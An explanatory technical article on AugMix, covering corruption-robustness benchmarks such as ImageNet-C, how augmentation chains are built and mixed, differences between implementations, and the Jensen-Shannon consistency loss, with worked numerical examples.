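# AugMix: mixed augmentation chains and the Jensen-Shannon consistency loss

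## Why classifiers fail on corrupted images, and how this is measured

AugMix is a method of training image classifiers to keep working on images that are noisy, blurred, foggy or badly compressed. Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019) proposed it for the common case in which nobody knows beforehand how the images a classifier receives in use will be damaged.

### How a classifier learns

An image classifier takes the pixels of an image and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list. The probabilities sum to one, and the class with the highest probability is the classifier's answer. The best-known list is from ImageNet, which has about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 classes. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are smaller datasets with 10 and 100 classes. Each has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, all 32 pixels square.

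Training requires a number that expresses how wrong a prediction is. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which depends on the probability $\hat{p}(y \mid x)$ that the network gives to the correct class $y$ of an image $x$:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \hat{p}(y \mid x)$$

If the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.1; at a probability of 0.1, it is about 2.3. Training adjusts the network's weights, one small batch of images at a time, to reduce the average loss over the training set. Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017) point out in *mixup* that this constrains the network only at the training images, and that a network with enough parameters can lower the loss by memorising them. A low training loss then doesn't determine how the network will respond to images slightly outside the training set.

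Data augmentation is the standard remedy. The training program alters each image at random, typically by shifting it a few pixels or mirroring it, and keeps the label. The aim is to teach the network which changes don't change an image's class (Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues, *AutoAugment*, 2018). The right changes depend on the data. For example, mirroring helps on CIFAR-10 but not on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits.

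### ImageNet-C and CIFAR-C

An ordinary test set comes from the same source as the training set, so a good score on it reveals little about how a classifier handles corrupted images. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C to measure this. It degrades the ImageNet validation images, the usual test set, with 15 corruptions: three kinds of noise (Gaussian, shot and impulse), four of blur (defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom), four weather effects (snow, frost, fog and brightness) and four digital effects (contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression). Each corruption has five severities, from barely noticeable to severe, which makes 75 degraded versions of the validation set. Where possible, the corruption also varies between images, so each image gets a different pattern of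 fog, for example. CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C, together called CIFAR-C, apply the same scheme to the CIFAR test images. All these corruptions are synthetic, unlike the paintings, toys and drawings in the later ImageNet-R.

The 15 corruptions stand in for whatever a classifier might meet after training. If a researcher trains a network on fog and then tests it on fog, the score will overstate how well the network handles other corruptions. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore ask researchers to keep the test corruptions out of training, and to say so if they do not. They allow other training data and other distortions, such as uniform noise. For tuning a method, they supply four extra corruptions: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and changes in colour saturation. Speckle noise is similar to the noises in the test, so even the original protocol left some room for argument about what counts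 as "unseen".

In *LAION-C* (2025), Li, Klein and colleagues argue that most ImageNet-C corruptions are no longer new to models trained on huge collections of web images, which already contain many blurred and heavily compressed pictures. They searched one such collection, LAION, for the names of the corruptions and related concepts, and easily found similar images. They also compared datasets using FID, which measures the distance between two image collections in a network's feature space. The distance from LAION was about 40 for ImageNet-C and about 70 for their own replacement test, whose distortions are far more artificial. A high ImageNet-C score may now reflect exposure to the test distortions as much as robustness. This objection applies much less to experiments like those on AugMix in 2019, which trained networks from scratch on ImageNet or CIFAR alone. The test also remains in use.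 *DINOv3* (2025), which presents a general-purpose image model, reports ImageNet-C results and claims the best score among the models compared.

### Corruption error and flip rate

Some corruptions are harder than others. Fog often hides an object where a change in brightness leaves it visible, and a plain average of error rates would let the hard corruptions dominate. Hendrycks and Dietterich adjust for this by dividing a classifier's errors by those of AlexNet, a network from 2012. Write $E_{s,c}$ for the error rate on corruption $c$ at severity $s$. The corruption error (CE) of a classifier $f$ is

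$$\mathrm{CE}_c^f = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{f}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}}$$

and the mean corruption error (mCE) is the average over all 15 corruptions:

$$\mathrm{mCE}^f = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{c} \mathrm{CE}_c^f$$

Papers report CE and mCE as percentages relative to AlexNet's error, which can be mistaken for the classifier's own error rate. A classifier with a CE of 65 on a corruption makes 65% as many errors as AlexNet does. On Gaussian noise, AlexNet misclassifies 88.6% of images, averaged over the five severities, so the classifier's own error rate is 0.65 × 88.6%, or about 57.6%. On brightness, AlexNet's error is only 56.5%, so the same CE means an error rate of about 36.7%. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and a worse network can score higher. SqueezeNet, a small network, has an mCE of 104.4.

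The formula can use a reference model other than AlexNet. *VLM-RobustBench (2026)* applies it to models that answer questions about images. Its reference is the model with the lowest accuracy on undamaged images, which is a different model for each of its two question sets. Two mCE values are comparable only if they share a reference and a set of corruptions. For CIFAR-C, Hendrycks and colleagues don't divide by a reference model's error. They report the plain average error rate, so 12% there means that the classifier gets 12% of the images wrong.

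A companion test, ImageNet-P, turns each validation image into a sequence of more than 30 frames with small changes, such as a gradual tilt or brightening. The flip probability is the chance that the classifier's prediction differs between neighbouring frames or, for noise, between a noisy frame and the clean one. Dividing this by AlexNet's flip probability gives the flip rate. The mean flip rate (mFR) is the average over ten kinds of change, and lower is again better.

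### The problem as it stood in 2019

Hendrycks and colleagues motivate AugMix by reporting that the error of modern classifiers rises from 22% on the usual ImageNet test set to 64% on ImageNet-C. They cite Hendrycks and Dietterich, but that pair of figures does not appear in the earlier paper. The closest equivalent there is for ResNet-50, a 50-layer network that later became the standard test bed for AugMix on ImageNet. ResNet-50 has a clean error of 23.9% and an mCE of 76.7. Converting its 15 corruption errors back into error rates, using the AlexNet figures listed in the paper, gives an average of about 61%, so the claim is sound in substance, although its exact source is unclear.

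By the same arithmetic, AlexNet's average error on ImageNet-C is about 79%, against 43.5% on clean images. The corruptions therefore raise AlexNet's error by about 35 percentage points and ResNet-50's by about 37. ResNet-50 is much more accurate on corrupted images only because it is much more accurate on clean ones. Hendrycks and Dietterich account for this with a second measure, relative mCE, which subtracts each network's clean error before dividing. On that measure ResNet-50 scores 105.0, slightly worse than AlexNet.

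Attempts to fix this had mixed results. Denoising the images before classification worsened ResNet-50's mCE from 76.7 to 82.1, probably because it removed fine detail along with the noise. Training the network to give matching predictions for clean images and copies with uniform noise did not help either, even on other kinds of noise. Larger networks did better, with ResNeXt-101 reaching 62.2. Adding training images repainted in other visual styles also helped, lowering ResNet-50's mCE to 69.3. This showed that training on one kind of variety could improve performance on quite different kinds of damage.

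The more obvious repair is to train on the corruptions themselves. Two earlier studies had shown how badly this can go.

Vasiljevic, Chakrabarti and Shakhnarovich (2016), in *Examining the Impact of Blur on Recognition by Convolutional Networks*, took VGG-16, a network already trained on mostly sharp ImageNet photographs, and trained it for three more passes over the data with various mixtures of sharp and blurred images. They then tested each version on several kinds of blur. The figures below are top-5 accuracies, the percentage of images for which the right class is among the network's five most probable.

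| Test images | Original network | Trained further on strong defocus blur only | Trained further on sharp images and four strengths of defocus blur | Trained further on sharp images and camera shake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 90.9 | 16.1 | 90.6 | 90.6 |
| Strong defocus blur | 61.0 | 88.4 | 87.0 | 82.4 |
| Camera shake | 69.0 | 60.5 | 80.8 | 88.8 |
| Horizontal motion blur | 83.3 | 28.0 | 80.7 | 88.5 |

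The network trained only on strong defocus blur became excellent at it, but got worse on camera shake and was nearly useless on everything else, including sharp photographs. Hendrycks and colleagues cite the study for this kind of failure, but the AugMix paper leaves out the more favorable results. When sharp images stayed in the training mixture, training on defocus blur helped with camera shake and the reverse, and Vasiljevic and colleagues recommend training on a diverse set of blurs. Even then, training on varied defocus blur made the network slightly worse on horizontal motion blur, which smears an image in one direction only.

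In a harsher test, reported in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) reduced ImageNet to 16 broad classes, such as dog, car and chair, and trained ResNet-50 networks from scratch on distorted images. A network trained on a single distortion beat human observers on that distortion by a large margin. But a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, did no better than guessing on uniform noise, although the two noises look much alike to people. The researchers then trained one network on every distortion except uniform noise, and another on every distortion except salt-and-pepper noise. Both networks did well on all eight of their training distortions but reached only 11 to 14% accuracy on the noise left out. Guessing gives 6.25%, and a network trained on that noise reaches more than 70%.

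Hendrycks and colleagues read both studies as evidence that networks memorise the particular corruptions in their training data. This is an interpretation, since the experiments measured the failure of a learned skill to carry over to other distortions. The studies also differ somewhat on whether training on a variety of distortions solves the problem. It worked fairly well among blurs, which resemble one another, but failed for noise even with eight distortions in the mixture. In the second study, apart from a few distortions that had others built into them, Geirhos and colleagues applied only one distortion to an image at a time, always from the same short list, so the network saw far less variety than random combinations would have given it.

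### AutoAugment, Mixup and the idea of AugMix

AugMix combines parts of two earlier augmentation methods. In AutoAugment, Cubuk and colleagues assembled 16 image operations, including rotation, shearing and reducing the number of colour levels. They then used reinforcement learning to search for the combinations, probabilities and strengths that gave the best accuracy on held-out images, which took about 15,000 GPU-hours for ImageNet. AugMix uses most of the same operations without the search.

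Mixup, the method of Zhang and colleagues, blends two training images $x_i$ and $x_j$ pixel by pixel, and blends their labels in the same proportion:

$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)x_j, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda)y_j$$

Here $\lambda$ is a random number between 0 and 1, so each blend is a convex combination, a weighted average whose weights are non-negative and sum to one. An image that is 70% cat and 30% truck gets a label in the same proportions. AugMix also averages images, but only versions of the same image, so the label can stay the same.

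AugMix builds three augmentation chains for each training image. Each chain applies one to three randomly chosen operations in succession, none of which may overlap with the test corruptions. AugMix averages the outputs of the three chains with random weights, then averages the result with the original image so that the altered copy doesn't differ too much from it. It makes two such copies of every image. The training loss is the usual cross-entropy on the original plus a consistency loss, which grows as the network's predictions for the original and the two copies differ more.

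## How AugMix builds and mixes augmentation chains

AugMix makes an altered copy of a training image in five steps. Before these steps, Hendrycks and colleagues apply the usual random cropping and mirroring to produce the starting image, $x_{\text{orig}}$.

1. Start with a blank image, $x_{\text{aug}}$, whose pixels are all zero.
2. Draw three random weights, $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$, that sum to one.
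3. Build three augmentation chains. For each chain, draw its operations, apply them to $x_{\text{orig}}$, multiply the result by the chain's weight and add it to $x_{\text{aug}}$.
4. Draw a random number $m$ between 0 and 1.
5. Return $m\,x_{\text{orig}} + (1-m)\,x_{\text{aug}}$.

Every chain starts from $x_{\text{orig}}$, so damage in one chain doesn't carry over into the next. The training program runs the five steps twice for each image, with new random draws, to produce two different copies.

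### The nine operations

AugMix uses nine of AutoAugment's operations. Four change the image's colours and five move the image. The paper's pseudocode doesn't specify how strong the operations are, but the code that Google (2019) released does, using a severity scale up to 10. Each time the code applies an operation, it draws a level $\ell$ uniformly between 0.1 and a maximum (3 by default), then converts the level into degrees, pixels or whatever unit the operation needs.

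The table gives the conversions. A colour image stores a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 255 for each pixel. $W$ is the image's width or height in pixels, and $\lfloor\,\rfloor$ means rounding down.

| Operation | Effect | Strength at level $\ell$ | Range at the default severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| autocontrast | Stretches each colour's values until they run from 0 to 255 | fixed | – |
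| equalize | Remaps each colour's values so that all are about equally common | fixed | – |
| posterize | Reduces the number of levels per colour | keeps $4-\lfloor 0.4\ell\rfloor$ bits | 16 or 8 levels |
| solarize | Inverts every value at or above a threshold | threshold $256-\lfloor 25.6\ell\rfloor$ | 254 down to 180 |
| rotate | Turns the image | $\lfloor 3\ell\rfloor$ degrees, either way | 0 to 8° |
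| shear_x, shear_y | Slants the image horizontally or vertically | slope of $0.03\ell$, either way | 0.003 to 0.09 |
| translate_x, translate_y | Shifts the image sideways or up and down | $\lfloor \ell W/30\rfloor$ pixels, either way | up to a tenth of $W$ |

Most of these changes are mild. The paper gives rotations of 2° and −15° as examples, but at the default severity the code rotates an image by at most 8°. A translation moves a 32-pixel CIFAR image by at most three pixels, and because of the rounding, about 29% of translations don't move it at all. Posterize is the exception, because even its lowest severity reduces an ordinary image from 256 levels per colour to 16. Autocontrast and equalize always act at full strength, although they change little in an image that already uses the whole range of values evenly.

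AugMix draws a new severity level each time it applies an operation, a detail that is easy to miss. Norman Mu, a co-author of the paper, explained this on GitHub as normster, in *[BUG] AugMix*, after a widely used image library had fixed the severity at its maximum. He apologised that the paper and code had not made it clearer. The average level under Google's scheme is 1.55, so fixing it at 3 roughly doubles the typical strength of a rotation or shear.

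The later torchvision version of AugMix also differs from the original. According to PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.transforms.autoaugment*, it chooses among only three strengths at the default severity, and the weakest is zero. A rotation is therefore 0°, 3.3° or 6.7° in either direction, and a third of all rotations, shears and translations leave the image unchanged.

KerasAug, an add-on for the Keras library, differs more. Its *Source code for keras_aug.layers.augmentation.auto.aug_mix* has the same nine operations, but the solarize threshold rises with severity instead of falling. At the default setting, the threshold lies between about 2 and 76, so the operation inverts nearly the whole image, whereas Google's code inverts only the brightest parts.

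### Drawing a chain

In the pseudocode, each chain draws three operations, $\text{op}_1$, $\text{op}_2$ and $\text{op}_3$, and then picks one of three options with equal probability:

- apply $\text{op}_1$ alone
- apply $\text{op}_1$, then $\text{op}_2$
- apply $\text{op}_1$, then $\text{op}_2$, then $\text{op}_3$

Google's code reaches the same result in a different order. It first draws a chain length of one, two or three, and then draws that many operations. The pseudocode doesn't specify whether a chain can contain the same operation twice, but in the code it can, because each draw is from the full list of nine.

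This gives 9 chains of one operation, 9 × 9 = 81 of two and 9 × 9 × 9 = 729 of three, or 819 in total. Without repeats there would be 9 + 72 + 504 = 585. The 819 sequences are not equally likely, because each length has a probability of one third. On average, a particular one-operation chain comes up once in 27 draws, and a particular three-operation chain once in 2,187. Some sequences also have the same effect, such as shifting an image sideways and then down, or down and then sideways.

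A copy contains three chains, and their order doesn't matter because the program draws their weights from the same distribution. That leaves about 92 million possible sets of three chains, before any variation in severity or weights. The policy that AutoAugment found for ImageNet, as listed in the PyTorch code, has 25 pairs of operations, each with a set strength. The 92 million figure overstates AugMix's variety somewhat, because many of the sets look similar. Even so, a network is very unlikely to see exactly the same copy twice, so it has no fixed set of distortions to memorise.

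The average chain has two operations, so the average copy has six. About 76% of chains include at least one operation that moves the image, and nearly 99% of copies contain at least one such chain. Nearly every copy therefore overlays versions of the picture that don't quite line up, except when a shift or rotation rounds to zero.

### Drawing the weights

Written as one formula, the altered copy is

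$$x_{\text{augmix}} = m\,x_{\text{orig}} + (1-m)\sum_{i=1}^{3} w_i\,\text{chain}_i(x_{\text{orig}})$$

Both averaging steps are convex combinations, so every pixel of the result stays within the range of the values that went into it. Hendrycks and colleagues considered combining the images by alpha compositing, but chose weighted averages because they are simpler.

The weights $(w_1, w_2, w_3)$ come from a Dirichlet distribution, which generates random lists of non-negative numbers that sum to one. The number $m$ comes from a Beta distribution, which does the same for a split in two, $m$ and $1-m$. A single parameter, $\alpha$, controls both:

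$$p(w_1,w_2,w_3) \propto (w_1 w_2 w_3)^{\alpha-1}, \qquad p(m) \propto \big(m(1-m)\big)^{\alpha-1}$$

At the default value, $\alpha = 1$, the exponents are zero and both densities are flat, so every set of weights is equally likely, and so is every value of $m$ between 0 and 1.

The average shares follow from symmetry. Swapping $m$ and $1-m$ leaves the Beta distribution unchanged, so both must average $1/2$. The three chain weights are likewise interchangeable and sum to one, so each averages $1/3$. The program draws $m$ independently of the weights, which means that the average share of a chain in the final image is the product of two averages:

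$$\mathbb{E}[(1-m)\,w_i] = \tfrac{1}{2}\times\tfrac{1}{3} = \tfrac{1}{6}$$

On average, a copy is thus half original, with a sixth from each chain. These averages hold for any $\alpha$, but $\alpha$ changes how much individual copies vary around them, as the standard deviations show.

| $\alpha$ | Standard deviation of $m$ (average 0.50) | Standard deviation of each $w_i$ (average 0.33) |
|---|---|---|
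| 0.1 | 0.46 | 0.41 |
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.08 |

With a very small $\alpha$, nearly all the weight falls on one version of the image, so about half of the copies are almost identical to the original and the other half are almost entirely the output of a single chain. With a very large $\alpha$, every copy mixes all four versions in close to their average shares, so none is strongly altered. MosaicML's *Source code for composer.algorithms.augmix.augmix* (2022), which adds AugMix to the Composer training library, describes the two extremes similarly.

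The default, $\alpha = 1$, lies between these extremes and still produces quite uneven mixtures. The largest of the three chain weights averages 0.61, the middle one 0.28 and the smallest 0.11. The original makes up more than 90% of the image in one out of ten copies, and less than 10% in another one out of ten.

### One photograph and one pixel

Hendrycks and colleagues illustrate the method with a photograph of a turtle. Suppose that such a photograph is 224 pixels square after cropping, and that AugMix draws the following chains for it:

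- Chain 1 has one operation and turns the turtle by 6°.
- Chain 2 has two operations. It slants the image by a slope of 0.05, which moves the bottom edge about 11 pixels sideways relative to the top, and then shifts everything down by 15 pixels.
- Chain 3 has three operations. It equalizes the colours, shifts the image 10 pixels to the right and posterizes it to 16 levels per colour.

The program has also drawn the weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and $m = 0.4$. One pixel on the pale rim of the turtle's shell has a red value of 200 in the original. Chain 1 has rotated a slightly darker part of the rim into this position, so the value there is 180. Chain 2 has moved a dark patch of shell there, with a value of 100. In chain 3, equalizing has brightened the rim and posterizing has rounded the value to 240.

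The mixture of the three chains is

$$0.5 \times 180 + 0.3 \times 100 + 0.2 \times 240 = 168$$

and averaging it with the original gives

$$0.4 \times 200 + 0.6 \times 168 = 180.8$$

The program does the same for the green and blue values and for every other pixel, with the same weights. In the finished image, the original turtle makes up 40%, the turned one 30%, the slanted one 18% and the recoloured one 12%. A viewer would see the turtle clearly in its original place, with a slightly tilted double around it and two weaker outlines, the fainter in odd colours. The operations that move the image leave empty strips along the edges. Google's code fills these with black, so the borders of the finished image are somewhat darker than in the original.

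### What happens to the numbers in code

A classifier normally receives pixel values after normalisation, which subtracts a fixed mean $\mu$ and divides by a fixed standard deviation $\sigma$. In the pseudocode, AugMix mixes the images first and leaves normalisation to a later stage. Google's code normalises each version first and then mixes. A comment in the code notes that the order makes no difference, which takes one line to check:

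$$\sum_i w_i\,\frac{x_i-\mu}{\sigma} = \frac{\sum_i w_i x_i - \mu\sum_i w_i}{\sigma} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i x_i\right) - \mu}{\sigma}$$

The last step works because the weights sum to one. It would fail for weights with any other sum.

Rounding makes a small difference. The original implementation by Hendrycks and colleagues converts the image to whole numbers from 0 to 255 before each operation, because the image library requires them, but it mixes in decimals, so the pixel in the example would reach the network as 180.8. The MosaicML version mixes the unnormalised images and then returns an ordinary 8-bit image, which truncates the value to 180. This error of less than one level in 256 is tiny compared with the changes the augmentations make.

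The pseudocode also differs from Google's code, because $m$ is the original's share of the mix in the pseudocode but that share is $1-m$ in the code. With the example's $m = 0.4$, the code would return 0.6 × 200 + 0.4 × 168 = 187.2 instead of 180.8. Over many images the difference disappears, because a draw of 0.4 is as likely as a draw of 0.6. It would matter only if someone made the distribution asymmetric.

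One later version, MIT's *Source code for rai_toolbox.augmentations.augmix._implementation* (2023), allows this. It follows Google's formula but accepts two separate parameters for the Beta distribution. Setting them to 2 and 1 gives an average $m$ of two thirds. A user going by the pseudocode would then expect mostly original copies, but would get copies that are on average only one third original.

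### Why the chains are mixed

Hendrycks and colleagues object to the simpler way of getting variety, applying more and more operations in a row, because the image gradually becomes unrecognisable. Each operation works on the output of the one before, so the damage compounds. In an ordinary photograph with few bright areas, solarize at the default severity may change hardly anything. But if equalize comes first, it spreads the values evenly over the whole range, and solarize can then invert up to about 30% of them. A posterize after that merges many of the resulting shades, and no later operation can separate them.

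AugMix limits the drift by keeping chains short and running them side by side. An average copy contains six operations, as noted above, but each version of the image in it has gone through only two on average. The final averaging with the original, which Hendrycks and colleagues call a "skip connection", pulls the result back further. The size of this effect follows from the mixing formula. Subtracting the original from both sides gives

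$$x_{\text{augmix}} - x_{\text{orig}} = (1-m)\sum_{i=1}^{3} w_i\big(\text{chain}_i(x_{\text{orig}}) - x_{\text{orig}}\big)$$

The chain weights average the three chains' deviations from the original image, and the factor $1-m$ then shrinks the result, by half on average. The copy is therefore never further from the original, in pixel values, than the most heavily altered of the three chain outputs.

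This protection is a matter of probability, because the harm from a chain that ruins the image depends on how much weight that chain happens to get. At $\alpha = 1$, a single chain makes up more than half of the finished copy about 17% of the time. Without the final averaging, the figure would be 75%. An altered copy of Google's file circulating on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and code, has this step switched off, so anyone who reuses it gets much harsher images than the paper describes.

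The same averaging also has a drawback, since the network can learn little from a copy that is 95% original. In *AugMax*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2021) offer some evidence of both the benefit and the drawback. They fed images from three classes to a network trained on CIFAR-10 with only mirroring and small shifts, then plotted its features, the numbers it computes just before its final output. Unaltered images formed tight, well-separated clusters, one for each class. AugMix made each cluster wider, but very few copies came close to the boundaries between classes.

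This supports Hendrycks and colleagues' argument, since the copies varied widely and the network could still classify them correctly, though the plot covers only one network and three classes. Wang and colleagues see the empty space near the boundaries as a weakness, because the network rarely trains on hard cases. Their method, AugMax, draws the operations at random as AugMix does, but then searches for the values of $m$ and $w$ that most increase the classifier's loss. This alone improved only marginally on AugMix, and the larger gains they report also required a redesigned normalisation layer in the network. Random weights therefore seem to work nearly as well as weights chosen by this search, at least in an otherwise unchanged network.

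### What overlaid copies look like

Averaging two versions of an image that differ only in colour produces intermediate colours. If the versions are misaligned, the result resembles a double exposure. Flat areas such as a clear sky stay almost the same, because a shifted patch of sky overlaps more sky. The visible changes are at the edges of objects and in fine textures.

For example, suppose the pixel values in a single row jump from 0 to 200. The original has a share of 40%, as in the turtle example. The three chains shift the row to the right by one, two and three pixels, and their shares are 30%, 18% and 12%, respectively.

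| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Mixed copy | 0 | 0 | 80 | 140 | 176 | 200 |

The sharp jump has become a short ramp. CIFAR images normally shift by one to three pixels at the default severity, so their edges often soften in this way, which looks like blur. On a 224-pixel image, shifts can reach 22 pixels, far enough to separate the steps of the ramp into distinct, sharp outlines. Narrow stripes can vanish if a shifted copy puts its dark stripes where the original has light ones.

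This complicates the claim that mixing keeps images realistic. No camera produces a turtle with three faint outlines in a normal exposure, so a mixed copy is, strictly speaking, no more natural than the image a long chain produces. But mixing does preserve the object's general shape, position and much of its original detail, which is what matters for keeping the label correct.

### When an alteration changes the class

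AugMix relies on the altered copy still showing the same kind of object as the original. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that this can fail, which they call manifold intrusion, a term from earlier work on Mixup. The manifold is the small subset of possible pixel patterns that look like real images. An intrusion happens when an altered image lands in a region that belongs to another class but is still trained on with its original label.

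One example is histogram colour swapping, which changes the overall distribution of colours in a photograph. In a photograph of a bird, it leaves the bird's shape intact and the picture clear, but it changes the colour of the plumage, which helps distinguish one species from another. A person who saw only the altered picture could reasonably name a different class, so image quality is a poor guide to whether an alteration is safe. The same operation might be harmless in a dataset with a single class for all birds, such as CIFAR-10.

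Some of AugMix's nine operations carry a milder form of the risk posed by histogram colour swapping, which is not among them. Autocontrast and equalize treat red, green and blue separately, so they can shift an object's hue. Solarize can turn white feathers nearly black because it changes a pixel value of 240 to 15 whenever the threshold is 240 or lower. At the default severity, this happens in about four out of five draws.

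Mixing helps here too, because the final image usually keeps much of the original's colour. When mixing doesn't help enough, the consistency loss makes the problem worse by teaching the network to ignore a difference it needs for classification.

More mixing can also increase error. When Hendrycks and colleagues combined AugMix with Mixup, the CIFAR-10-C error of a Wide ResNet, a common mid-sized network, rose from 11.2% with AugMix alone to 13.3%. They suggest that the combination may cause more manifold intrusion, but the error could also have risen because the doubly blended images were too hard to learn from.

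## How the Jensen-Shannon consistency loss works

The consistency loss depends on how much the network's predictions differ across the original image and its two altered copies. Hendrycks and colleagues measure this difference with the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD), which builds on entropy and KL divergence from information theory.

### Entropy and KL divergence

The entropy of a prediction $p$ expresses how uncertain it is. If $p(c)$ is the probability of class $c$, the entropy is

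$$H(p) = -\sum_c p(c)\ln p(c)$$

where a class with zero probability adds nothing. Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability, and it reaches its maximum, $\ln K$, when $K$ classes share the probability equally. Natural logarithms give the result in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. With two classes, the prediction (0.9, 0.1) has an entropy of 0.325 nats and (0.5, 0.5) has 0.693.

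The KL (Kullback-Leibler) divergence compares $p$ with a second prediction $q$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_c p(c)\ln\frac{p(c)}{q(c)}$$

The KL divergence $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$ is zero if the distributions $p$ and $q$ are identical and positive otherwise. If the true classes follow $p$, the average cross-entropy of $q$ is $H(p) + \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$, so the KL divergence is the extra loss from predicting $q$ instead of $p$. A training label puts all its probability on one class, so its entropy is zero and the ordinary classification loss equals $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$ with the label as $p$ and the prediction as $q$.

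KL divergence is an awkward measure of disagreement between two predictions because it depends on their order. If $p = (0.9, 0.1)$ and $q = (0.5, 0.5)$, then $\mathrm{KL}(p \| q)$ is 0.368 but $\mathrm{KL}(q \| p)$ is 0.511. KL divergence also has no upper limit, and $\mathrm{KL}(p \| q)$ is infinite if $q$ gives zero probability to a class that has positive probability under $p$.

### The full loss

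Call the prediction for the original $p_1$ and the predictions for the two copies $p_2$ and $p_3$. The AugMix loss for an image of class $y$ is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{AugMix}} = -\ln p_1(y) + \lambda\,\mathrm{JSD}(p_1, p_2, p_3)$$

The first term is the usual cross-entropy, and it applies only to the original. The copies enter only through the second term, which doesn't contain the label. To compute the JSD, the program averages the three predictions class by class and then takes the mean KL divergence from that average:

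$$M = \frac{p_1+p_2+p_3}{3}, \qquad \mathrm{JSD}(p_1,p_2,p_3) = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{i=1}^{3}\mathrm{KL}(p_i\,\|\,M)$$

The loss compares only the network's final class probabilities for the three versions. It does not compare features inside the network, although Hendrycks and colleagues might seem to suggest this when they write that the network should "embed" the versions similarly.

The weight $\lambda$ sets how much disagreement counts relative to cross-entropy. The AugMix paper gives no value for $\lambda$. Wightman (2020) sets it to 12 in the image library timm, whose version of the loss follows Google's ImageNet training script. *How to augment your ViTs?* (2021), a study of consistency losses in other network designs, also gives 12 as the value used in AugMix.

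### A worked example

Suppose there are only two classes, cat and dog, and the image shows a cat. The network assigns cat a fairly high probability for the original and a lower one for the first augmented copy. For the second copy, it rates cat about as likely as dog.

| Version | Prediction (cat, dog) | KL divergence from $M$ | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.116 | 0.325 |
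| Copy 1 | (0.7, 0.3) | 0 | 0.611 |
| Copy 2 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.087 | 0.693 |
| Mean of the three | (0.7, 0.3) | 0.068 | 0.543 |

The JSD is the mean of the KL divergences, 0.068 nats. With $\lambda = 12$, the penalty is about 0.81, while the cross-entropy on the original is $-\ln 0.9$, or about 0.105. Nearly nine tenths of the total loss of 0.92 comes from disagreement among the three predictions, although all of them are compatible with the right answer.

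The last column leads to the same number by another route. Writing out the KL divergences and collecting the terms that contain $M$ gives

$$\mathrm{JSD} = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{i}\sum_c p_i(c)\ln p_i(c) - \sum_c M(c)\ln M(c) = H(M) - \frac{1}{3}\sum_{i} H(p_i)$$

The average prediction, (0.7, 0.3), has an entropy of 0.611. Subtracting the mean entropy of the three predictions, 0.543, leaves 0.068 again. In this form, the JSD is the uncertainty that averaging adds. Three predictions of (0.5, 0.5) are very uncertain, but averaging them adds no uncertainty, so their JSD is zero.

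Hendrycks and colleagues interpret the JSD in terms of information. If one of the three versions is picked at random and a class is drawn from the network's prediction for it, the JSD is the average amount that the class alone reveals about which version was picked. Before the draw, each version has a chance of one third, which gives an uncertainty of $\ln 3$, or 1.099 nats. If the class is "dog", the original's chance falls to 1/9 and copy 2's rises to 5/9, which lowers the uncertainty to 0.937. "Cat" lowers it only to 1.071. Since "cat" comes up 70% of the time, the average uncertainty after the draw is 1.031, and the average gain is the same 0.068 nats. If the network's predictions for all three versions were identical, the class would reveal nothing about which one was picked.

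### How the penalty changes the predictions

Training follows the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with each of the network's outputs. Differentiating the entropy form of the JSD gives

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{JSD}}{\partial p_i(c)} = -\frac{1}{3}\big(\ln M(c)+1\big) + \frac{1}{3}\big(\ln p_i(c)+1\big) = \frac{1}{3}\ln\frac{p_i(c)}{M(c)}$$

The derivative is positive when a version gives a class a higher probability than the average, so training lowers that probability. It is negative when the version gives a lower probability, and zero when the two are equal. The formula is the same for all three versions, so the prediction for the original moves towards those for the copies, and theirs move towards it.

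A network doesn't output probabilities directly. It produces a raw score for each class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. Carrying the derivative back through softmax gives, for the logit $z_i(c)$,

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{JSD}}{\partial z_i(c)} = \frac{1}{3}\,p_i(c)\left[\ln\frac{p_i(c)}{M(c)} - \mathrm{KL}(p_i\,\|\,M)\right]$$

The next table applies this to the "cat" logit in the example. Training lowers the logit when the number is positive and raises it when the number is negative.

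| Version | From 12 × JSD | From cross-entropy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | +0.49 | −0.10 | +0.39 |
| Copy 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Copy 2 | −0.85 | 0 | −0.85 |

The loss doesn't push the prediction for copy 1 in either direction, because that prediction happens to equal the average. It pushes the prediction for copy 2 strongly towards "cat". But it also lowers the network's confidence in its correct prediction for the original, because the consistency term is nearly five times as strong there as the cross-entropy. The network uses the same weights for all three versions, so the actual training step is a compromise between these pushes. As the predictions for the copies get closer to the one for the original, the consistency term lowers that confidence less, and cross-entropy can raise it again.

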